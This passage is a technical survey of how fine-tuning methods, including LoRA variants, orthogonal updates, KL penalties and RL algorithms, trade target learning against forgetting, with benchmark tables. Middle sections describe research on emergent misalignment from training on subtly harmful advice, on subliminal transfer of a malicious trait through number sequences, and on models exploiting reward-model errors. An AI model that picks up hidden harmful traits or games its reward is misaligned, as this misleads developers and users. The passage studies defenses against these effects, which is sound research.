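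Only starting in the weak directions isn't enough. In both Huang and colleagues' benchmark and the tuned comparison, MiLoRA usually forgot more than LoRA.

KeepLoRA keeps LoRA's update out of the strongest directions throughout training. In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, this restriction came with much lower target performance. The table compares KeepLoRA with ordinary LoRA at the same rank.

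| Model and target | LoRA: target | LoRA: general | KeepLoRA: target | KeepLoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 42.5 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen, medicine | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama, mathematics | 24.1 | 36.6 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama, medicine | 38.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 39.5 |

In the Qwen medicine run, KeepLoRA preserved general ability almost perfectly, but the medical score ended below the original model's 46.4. On Llama mathematics, it lost nearly half of the original score of 27.8. It beat LoRA on both measures only on Llama medicine, where neither method improved on the original model. These are single runs at the shared learning rate, so a different rate might improve the trade-off.

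Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, propose a stricter method called subspace tuning and report much better results. Let D be the step that the optimizer would normally take in a weight matrix. Subspace tuning replaces it with

(I − UUᵀ) D (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the strongest input directions of the matrix and those of U are its strongest output directions. The left factor removes any change to the protected outputs, and the right factor removes any response to the protected inputs. The default protects 99 percent of the directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so the update has rank at most 41 and only 1,681 free numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536. Rectangular matrices leave more room.

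A two-by-two example shows the drawbacks such a restriction can have. Let the weight matrix again have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and protect its stronger direction, (1, 0). Training can then change only the lower right entry, so it can't raise the second output for the input (1, 0). For the input (0.8, 0.6), raising the second output by 0.6 requires adding 1 to that entry. This also shifts the output for the input (0, 1) by 1, whereas the smallest unrestricted update would shift it by only 0.36. The method protects behavior that relies on strong directions but not behavior that relies on weak ones.

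In a large model, most inputs have some component in the weak directions, so the model may have enough room to learn. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on science problems with written-out reasoning, then tested their old abilities in science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on these tests by 30 to 40 points at every size. With subspace tuning, models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about 1 percent of their original scores and did better on the new task.

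Choosing a version of the method still involves a trade-off between learning and retention. The strictest version fixes the protected directions at the start. Another recomputes them every ten steps, which opens up new directions as the weights change. Across four subjects, this second version matched ordinary fine-tuning's target accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it lost about 3 to 5 more points of old ability than the strictest version.

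Smaller steps could also explain part of the benefit. If a step points in a random direction, keeping only 41 of 4,096 directions on each side shrinks it to about 1 percent of its length. At the same learning rate, subspace tuning may therefore change the weights far less than full fine-tuning. A comparison would have to include full fine-tuning at much lower learning rates before the benefit could be attributed to the choice of directions.

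A small experiment by Chavan and colleagues suggests that direction is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples until it fit them almost perfectly and compared several places to apply the restriction.

| What the method restricts | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences | Share of the weight change outside the allowed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
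| The gradient, before the optimizer uses it | 0.72 | 69% |
| Both the gradient and the optimizer's step | 3.28 | 0% |
| The optimizer's step only (subspace tuning) | 0.13 | 0% |

Restricting only the gradient still lets part of the step into the protected directions, because Adam rescales each entry separately. Two other versions kept the change entirely within the allowed directions, but one did 25 times as much damage as the other, and more than the version that restricted only the gradient. This may be because Adam scales its steps to the size of recent gradients. When Adam is given only the small restricted gradient, it enlarges what is left to a normal step, whereas applying the restriction after Adam has processed the full gradient keeps the step small.

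### Caps and badly chosen learning rates

Bounded updates such as ETHER and DeLoRA limit how far a high learning rate can push the weights. This is useful, but it doesn't mean they preserve more than LoRA at a good learning rate.

Suppose LoRA reaches its best target score with an update of size 3, and a capped method can't go beyond 5. At a good learning rate, the cap has no effect. At a rate ten times higher, LoRA's update might grow to 30 while the capped one stops at 5, and the capped method would look much safer. The cap therefore helps a developer who can't search for a good learning rate, but may not help one who has already found it.

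For every orthogonal matrix R, the update W₀(R − I) has at most twice the Frobenius norm of W₀, so HRA and OFT are bounded methods too. In the image experiments, HRA's advantage depended heavily on how the learning rates were chosen. Li and colleagues taught the generator a particular cat with six methods at eight learning rates and four sizes. HRA changed unrelated pictures least in 25 of 32 comparisons at a shared rate, but at only one of the four sizes when each method had its own best rate. HRA's best rate was higher than LoRA's at all four sizes, so its advantage at a shared rate arose partly because it needed a higher rate to learn the cat well.

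At the two largest sizes, HRA's drift at its best rate was 32.8, compared with 12.9 and 15.0 for LoRA. The bounds on HRA's and OFT's updates were far too loose to prevent this drift or OFT's near-total change to unrelated pictures, because an update up to twice the size of the original weights can still produce a completely different model.

Such a bound doesn't guarantee stable training either. In an additional test on Llama mathematics, all three runs of the largest HRA version failed at a learning rate of 10⁻². Among 540 mathematics runs at rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, only one failed, and it used PiSSA. Ordinary LoRA has no such bound, yet none of its runs failed in that range, though it forgot far more at some rates than at others.

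Zhao and colleagues found a clearer benefit on the target task. They tested their method on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, at learning rates from half to twice the tuned one. At each rate, they compared correcting the rotation whenever S reached its limit with correcting it once per pass. The limit's advantage was largest at twice the tuned rate, at 1.7 points, and the worst run with the limit there beat the best run without it. A fixed schedule with the same number of corrections recovered less than half of this advantage, so the timing mattered. This is evidence of robustness to a high learning rate, measured by what the model learned. The method limits stretching but not the total rotation, which can still grow as successive rotations are merged into the weights.

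ETHER's inability to make small changes can also reduce retention. An input whose component along the reflected direction is a tenth of its length changes by a fifth of its length, and an input entirely along that direction is reversed. At best, training can find a direction along which few inputs have a large component. DeLoRA avoids this problem, but its cap protects old abilities only if it is tight enough to prevent a damaging update.

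## Does a KL penalty protect behavior outside the target?

A KL penalty restricts a model's outputs, whereas LoRA, rotations and caps restrict its weights. Much of the interest in KL penalties comes from *RL's Razor* (September 2025). Shenfeld and colleagues report there that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, regardless of the training algorithm.

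### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by RL, with many different settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and scores on six benchmarks of old abilities. The supervised models lost old abilities as they improved at the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics, while the RL models improved with barely any change in their old scores. The RL runs used no KL penalty, so something else kept those models close to the original.

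The likely reason is that RL trains on the model's own answers. The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

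RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers also built a toy task called ParityMNIST, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an 8, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The researchers first trained the network on both this task and clothing recognition, then on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the RL version rewarded any correct answer.

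RL and supervised training with different labels fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while no measure of weight change explained more than 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

The toy task also allowed a stronger test, because its ideal solution is known. Suppose that for a picture of an 8 the original network gives each even digit 18 percent and each odd digit 2 percent. The closest perfectly accurate distribution gives each even digit 20 percent. Its KL divergence, with the new distribution first, is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a divergence of ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the ideal distribution for every picture and used it to label the data for supervised training. The resulting networks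 forgot even less than those trained with RL. Forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned, and supervised training could reach a good one without RL.

These experiments varied the algorithm and the data, but not the form of the update. The weight changes had full rank under every algorithm, so the results don't show whether a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with the same KL divergence forget the same amount.

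Later studies found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so divergence accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models with a larger divergence tended to forget more after training on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative after training on a dataset of biomedical questions. Each correlation in the 2026 paper is based on only six models, so these results are weak evidence against the law.

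### Why a good predictor can be a poor penalty

In the runs behind the forgetting law, the KL divergence was a by-product of the algorithm and the data. A penalty reduces it directly, and the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting may not hold in that case.

One problem, already visible in the two-by-two example, is that the penalty covers only the prompts it samples, which are usually the training prompts. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the average KL divergence over a set of prompts is approximately

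½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the outputs on those prompts. If the prompts are all mathematics problems, the main risk is a change that helps with mathematics, barely shifts the other probabilities there, and shifts answers about history a lot.

A small KL divergence on the old prompts limits how much behavior on them can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence over whole answers averages 0.02 on a set of old test questions, accuracy on them can't change by more than 10 percentage points. The same divergence on the new task guarantees nothing about the old questions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for RL and argues that a penalty on current-task inputs prevents forgetting only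 when the new data are close enough to the old. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar bound for supervised training, again using old prompts.

The penalty can also block the target change itself. How much it does so depends on the order of the two distributions. Consider a single token of a training answer, to which the original model gives probability p₀ and the tuned model p. Training minimizes −ln p + λKL, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With the original distribution first, the minimum is at

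p = (1 + λp₀)/(1 + λ).

With the tuned distribution first, an order known as reverse KL, the minimum satisfies

1/p = λ[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))].

The table gives the resulting p in percent, which is the most that unlimited training on this token would achieve.

| Original probability (%) | λ = 0.1, original first | λ = 0.1, tuned first | λ = 1, original first | λ = 1, tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
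| 10 | 92 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 97 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 91 | 69 | 50 | 9 |

With forward KL, where the original model comes first, the limit hardly depends on how unlikely the token used to be. Reverse KL allows nearly any increase in the probability of a token that was already fairly likely, but strongly limits the increase for one that the original model almost never produced. Even at λ = 0.1, such a token reaches only 69 percent, so the model produces a required sequence of ten such tokens correctly about 2 percent of the time.

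Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL, which puts the original model first, predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL in the toy task (it explained 96 percent of the variation, against 93 percent). But they compared the two as predictors, so the result doesn't show which is the better penalty.

### Tests in supervised fine-tuning

Two studies added a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, at the same strengths, and reached opposite conclusions.

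Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. Each run used LoRA at rank 32 and 1,000 examples. They also tested replay, which mixes data from earlier training into the new training. The original data weren't available, so they used ordinary web text, one passage for each new example. The table averages the results over all models and tasks, with seven seeds each. The gain is the improvement in similarity to the reference answers, on a 100-point scale, and forgetting is the average drop on the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

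| Penalty strength | No replay: gain | No replay: forgetting | Replay: gain | Replay: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The weakest KL penalty nearly halved forgetting, and the models learned slightly more than they did without it, so the protection doesn't come from learning less. The strongest penalty eliminated forgetting but prevented most of the learning. Replay without a penalty reduced forgetting more than the weakest penalty did, while the models learned almost the same amount. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

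Chavan and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to subspace tuning, their method, which keeps updates away from the strongest weight directions. They trained Qwen3-8B on financial questions with long written-out reasoning. Without a penalty, the average score on old abilities fell from 78.0 to 23.6. With penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it fell to 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6, respectively. The strongest penalty also lowered the financial score from 73.4 to 66.0, and the model could no longer solve any of the programming problems.

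On science questions, the scores for old abilities were 62.5, 60.1 and 64.3 at the same three penalty strengths, while the target score fell from 81.7 to 75.9. This experiment had no run without a penalty, so it shows only that a stronger penalty made little difference to retention.

The length of the training answers may explain part of the disagreement. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty usually compares the two models token by token along the supplied answers. At test time, the model generates its own answer, and an early departure from the original model's behavior puts it in a context that the penalty never covered. This can happen much more easily in a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens than in a headline. Neither study tests this explanation, and the studies also differ in model, amount of data and form of update.

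Riemer and colleagues present KL regularization as one of the two reasons that RL forgot less in *RL's Razor*. The RL runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, so its results support staying close to the original model but aren't direct evidence for using a penalty to do so.

### Tests on harmful generalization

The penalty has a clearer benefit against emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on subtly harmful answers about code, medicine, law and security. They computed the penalty on the training data. They then tested each model on questions from its training domain and on the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues.

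The target behavior here is the narrow harmful advice. Few developers would want it, but training on it tests whether a penalty can separate a target from its side effects. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in three of the four domains.

| Penalty strength | Code: target | Code: general | Medicine: target | Medicine: general | Law: target | Law: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
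| 0 | 51.6 | 4.0 | 51.7 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| 0.01 | 52.5 | 1.1 | 53.4 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.03 | 50.2 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.1 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 35.8 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Kaczér and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 0.1 for their main comparison, which reduced general misalignment by about 90 percent. But it also reduced the target behavior by 31 to 60 percent in these domains, so part of the protection came from the model learning less. The runs at 0.03 are more informative. In code, the model learned the target behavior almost as well as without a penalty, while general misalignment fell from 4.0 to 0.5 percent. In medicine, the penalty cut general misalignment by about half without reducing the target behavior. In law, it was much less effective at reducing general misalignment without also reducing the target behavior.

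Most of these results come from single runs, so the small differences mean little. The large drops are more convincing because they recur in all four domains and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Still, the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment appeared after a little more training without the penalty.

Adding a small amount of selected data preserved the target behavior better than the KL penalty did. Kaczér and colleagues scored ordinary question-and-answer pairs by how much less likely they were under misaligned models than under the original, removed refusals, and added the highest-scoring pairs to the training data. With 5 percent extra data, the medical model gave misaligned answers to 1.5 percent of general questions and still learned the target behavior fully (52.4 percent). In the 32-billion-parameter model, general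 misalignment after medical training was 7.9 percent with this method and 2.5 percent with the KL penalty, but the penalty again removed much of the target behavior.

A penalty can also be narrower than KL. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how a hidden trait passes from one model to another through harmless-looking data. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious, had it write number sequences, and trained a second copy on them. The second copy gave misaligned answers to 29.55 percent of open-ended questions. The table shows this rate and the accuracy on the number task under two kinds of penalty, averaged over three seeds.

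| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55 | 99.87 |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.06 | 96.36 |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.87 | 91.11 |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.57 | 87.55 |
| Penalty on one direction | 6.45 | 99.88 |

To find the direction, the researchers measured how malicious instructions, compared with neutral ones, changed the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of responses. During training, they tracked how far the model had drifted in that direction, δ, and added

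λ[max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

to the loss. The penalty is zero while δ stays between the limits τ_low and τ_high, so all other changes, and small changes in this direction, are free.

The strongest KL penalty left the fewest misaligned answers but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while the penalty on one direction didn't lower it at all. The rates of misalignment are close given the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 3.2 and 5.3 points), so the main difference is in accuracy. The penalty on one direction can also lower accuracy, though. When Liu and colleagues used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from picking up a preference for an animal, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points. Unlike a KL penalty, it also requires knowing which trait to look for.

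### When an output penalty helps

The most reliable way to improve a KL penalty is to compute it on prompts that resemble the behavior worth protecting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) did this with replay data and found less forgetting than with ordinary training on the same data, even when the original model had written the replay data. The study used a penalty strength of 10, far higher than the other studies did. A penalty this strong is more practical on replay data than on training answers, where it directly opposes the target. Riemer and colleagues had less success with text written by the model because it wasn't varied enough, so they used web text instead.

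Replay can also help when a penalty alone is too restrictive. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, point out that a trust region around the old solutions may contain no good solution to the new task. Replay steers training toward weights that suit both old and new tasks. In their experiments on image generation and robot control, combining replay with the penalty retained more than either method alone.

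The penalty on training prompts is safest when the target is close to what the original model already does. Kaczér and colleagues tested an extreme case by training models on arithmetic with redefined operators, such as swapping plus and times. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on three versions of this task. With a KL penalty of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 percent. When the operators kept their usual meaning, the penalty did no harm.

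A model can have a low starting score and still be close to the target. With the same penalty, the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Its score rose from 0 to 44.6 percent with the penalty and reached 41.6 percent without it. The answers in this test are phrases from the accompanying passage, so the original model may already have given them a reasonable probability, whereas it would have given almost all its probability to 5 as the answer to 2 + 3. A developer can check how close the target is before training by measuring the probability that the original model gives to the training answers.

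The penalty's strength has to be tuned, because the same value can have different effects in different training setups. In RL on school mathematics problems, Kaczér and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 87.7 to 61.3 percent, below the original model's 66.3. Tuning should also cover lower learning rates without a penalty. Riemer and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues each used one learning rate in these supervised comparisons, so a lower rate alone might have provided some of the same protection.

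## Does the form of the update matter in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has several built-in limits on how far the model moves from its starting point, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the developer has to add them. Using a low-rank or orthogonal update may therefore do less to reduce side effects in RL.

### The built-in limits

The two main uses of RL on language models differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In training on checkable rewards, a program computes the reward instead, for example by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one.

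Both kinds of training usually maximize

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)].

The average is over answers that the model wrote at the start of the current step. A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability the model now gives to a token divided by the probability it gave at the start of the step. With the common choice ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage from 10 to 12 percent improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't. For a token at 0.1 percent, the improvement stops at 0.12 percent. The clipping limit resets at every step, so if the rare token's probability grew 1.2-fold each time, it could still reach 50 percent in about 34 steps.

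PPO (proximal policy optimization), the classic algorithm for RLHF, estimates the advantage with a separate network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is common with checkable rewards, samples several answers to each prompt. In its simplest version, the advantage is an answer's reward minus the group's average. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

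Developers often add a KL penalty by replacing the reward r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model before RL. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). This solution doesn't depend on the form of the update. If LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached it, they would answer the training prompts identically, but they could still differ on every other prompt.

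### Drift and reward in RLHF

RLHF dates from 2017 and became the standard way to train chat assistants after OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. An early worry was that the model would exploit errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

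R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL,

with α and β now denoting fitted constants. The peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1).

At a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each step also slowed the drift, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than the KL penalty did, though they couldn't explain why.

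Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new law that explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

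These curves show success at the target, not side effects. They are also a reason to be cautious about using KL divergence as a general measure of change, because Gao and colleagues found that RL took far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers to reach the same gold score.

### What a fixed reference model can preserve

A KL penalty can only protect skills the reference model already had. Suppose the reference model solves a puzzle 80 percent of the time. If training lowers that to 1 percent, the KL divergence on the puzzle rises from zero to at least 1.5, so the penalty discourages forgetting. Now suppose the reference model solved the puzzle 1 percent of the time and RL has raised that to 80 percent. In this case the penalty encourages forgetting, because keeping the new skill means a divergence of at least 3.2, while losing it can bring the divergence back to zero.

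Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models do lose skills they gained earlier in the same run, even when the set of training prompts never changes. As the model changes, it samples different answers, and different prompts produce a nonzero advantage. To show that this shift in answers and prompts causes forgetting, they saved the successful answers from an RL run and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings.

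For each prompt, they compared the model's best success rate so far with its current one. Averaged over the best rates, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points on mathematics, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end, so its average score rose by only 10.7. Its pass@64, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts, also fell from 77.3 to 68.8 percent.

In programming, where the original models already had a high pass@64, their stronger KL penalty preserved most of it but sharply reduced learning. In mathematics, both penalties limited learning and still allowed more forgetting than replaying earlier successful answers did. With replay, Qwen3-8B-Base kept a pass@64 of 75.5 and finished 6.9 points higher on single attempts than with standard RL.

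Shen and colleagues found that some forgetting still occurs with RL. A different form of update might prevent it, but they didn't vary the form, so their results don't show whether any would.

### LoRA and the alignment tax

The earliest evidence on form comes from *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, by Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers, and compared it with a fully fine-tuned model that another group had released. Judge models preferred the LoRA model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5 percent of the time, against 46.7 percent for the fully fine-tuned model. Without the KL penalty, the LoRA model's win rate was 48.2 percent.

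When Sun and colleagues trained a LoRA model without the penalty, its KL divergence grew to about six times its level under the standard penalty. LoRA therefore wasn't holding the outputs in place, which casts doubt on their suggestion that it makes the penalty unnecessary by restraining the model. The outputs didn't have to stay that close to the original model's for the win rate to be high.

They also had the models write biographies of 183 people and checked the individual facts.

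| Model | Correct facts (%) | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 39.7 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 39.4 | 26.7 |
| LoRA, no KL penalty | 38.4 | 33.9 |

With the penalty, LoRA almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. Part of this may be because the LoRA model wrote shorter biographies with fewer facts to get wrong. Length can't explain all of it, since LoRA without a penalty produced nearly as many facts as full fine-tuning and was still 3.9 points more accurate. LoRA also had the higher win rate, so it hadn't simply learned less. But Sun and colleagues didn't have the hardware to fully fine-tune a model themselves, so they compared LoRA with only one such model, whose settings another group had chosen.

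The loss of abilities after RLHF is called the alignment tax, and OpenAI's researchers had already seen it in InstructGPT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied it in OpenLLaMA-3B, mainly using rejection sampling, which repeatedly draws 32 answers per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

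LoRA, early stopping and penalties on weight changes all reduced these losses, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these methods. Averaging is the same as scaling back a finished update, which also improved many of Huang and colleagues' supervised models. In separate PPO experiments, a larger KL penalty preserved some of the old abilities, but averaging worked much better.

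The LoRA result is weaker evidence about RL than it seems. To test LoRA and the penalties, Lin and colleagues first ran full training, collected its best answers, and fine-tuned the starting model on them. The LoRA model was learning from another model's answers, so it lacked the protection that comes from learning from its own. It also needed a fairly large update. With LoRA on the MLP layers alone, only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward, though rank 16 was enough once the attention layers were included.

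### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Even when RL is free to change every weight, it seems to change them much less than supervised training does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights were the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, whereas LoRA updates are low-rank.

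Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on answers close to what the model already writes. The KL penalty and gradient clipping made little difference. Supervised training on the model's own filtered answers also left most of the weights unchanged, which supports their explanation.

However, many of the "unchanged" weights may have moved slightly. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of less than half that. Supervised training often uses higher learning rates, which would push more weights past this threshold regardless of which answers the model learned from. The high rank is also weak evidence of a complex update, since rounding alone can create many tiny singular values.

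*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) disputes that RL trains a distinct subnetwork. In two RL runs, no weight moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of its matrix. This is consistent with the earlier measurements. If a matrix has a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold is 0.0002, which is 20 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. Many weights can therefore move by more than that tolerance without any of them exceeding Verma's threshold.

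*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RL leaves the singular values of the weight matrices nearly unchanged and rotates their strongest singular directions only slightly. Full fine-tuning under RL therefore nearly preserves the singular values without being constrained to, while orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) guarantees that they stay the same. That would reduce OFT's advantage, although small updates to large matrices hardly change the singular values in any case. The paper predicts that methods tied to the strongest directions will transfer poorly from supervised training to RL, which would be a reason not to start LoRA from those directions, as PiSSA does.

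### Three forms compared on checkable rewards

The most direct comparison is in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, who repeated part of their supervised study with GRPO. They trained each model for 200 steps with full fine-tuning, OFT with block size 32, or LoRA at rank 8. The table gives the scores on the target and on the general tests.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics: target / general | Qwen, medicine: target / general | Llama, mathematics: target / general | Llama, medicine: target / general |
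|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 / 47.0 | 46.4 / 47.0 | 27.8 / 53.0 | 41.4 / 53.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.6 / 48.7 | 46.2 / 43.2 | 29.8 / 52.2 | 45.9 / 51.8 |
| OFT | 47.9 / 48.9 | 46.8 / 47.2 | 30.0 / 50.0 | 45.0 / 52.3 |
| LoRA | 46.9 / 48.3 | 47.1 / 42.8 | 28.8 / 52.2 | 45.0 / 53.5 |

With GRPO on Qwen mathematics, the three methods gave almost the same results. Full fine-tuning gained 12.27 points, OFT 12.60 and LoRA 11.63, and all three raised the general score by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The best and worst general scores were 0.6 points apart, compared with 10.2 after supervised training on the same subject. The gap also shrank in the other three settings: from 8.0 to 4.4 points on Qwen medicine, from 4.2 to 2.2 on Llama mathematics, and from 14.5 to 1.7 on Llama medicine.

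The results were good except when Qwen was trained on medicine. There, no method gained even one point on the target task, and full fine-tuning and LoRA each lost about 4 points of general ability. OFT lost none, but it lost the most when Llama was trained on mathematics. Each score comes from a single training run, so neither result establishes a ranking of the methods.

Learning from the model's own answers probably explains much of the narrowing, as the experiments in *RL's Razor* suggest. But Huang and colleagues also used lower learning rates for GRPO than for supervised training, by a factor of 50 for full fine-tuning and 20 for the other two methods, and this alone could have narrowed the gaps. On Qwen mathematics, OFT and LoRA both gained more with GRPO than with supervised training, so learning less doesn't explain the narrowing there.

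Longer training brought back some differences under repeated sampling. Huang and colleagues continued the Qwen mathematics runs to 500 steps.

| Method | One attempt: step 200 | One attempt: step 500 | 64 attempts: step 200 | 64 attempts: step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.6 | 48.9 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
| LoRA | 46.9 | 49.2 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| OFT | 47.9 | 47.8 | 77.2 | 75.8 |

OFT kept the most, but it was the only method that stopped improving on single attempts. The losses also come from very few questions. The score averages three tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions. The whole 4.9-point drop for full fine-tuning comes from three questions on one of these and two on the other.

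Verma reports a much larger loss after full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B with RL on mathematics. In thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 45.8 to 22.2 percent. A LoRA version of the same size scored 46.7 percent. The drop is far larger than the variation between repeated tests, but the fully fine-tuned model had trained for 200 steps and the LoRA model for only 100.

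Verma's explanation is that LoRA left the embedding and output layers untouched, while full fine-tuning changed them. LoRA also moved the weights only about a seventh as far overall, although that measurement compares a 32-billion-parameter LoRA model with a 14-billion-parameter fully fine-tuned one. In the fully fine-tuned model, the embedding and output layers changed by less than half as much, relative to their size, as the attention and MLP layers did. The changes to the embedding and output layers may still be the cause, but Verma doesn't report the obvious test, which is to repeat full fine-tuning with those layers frozen.

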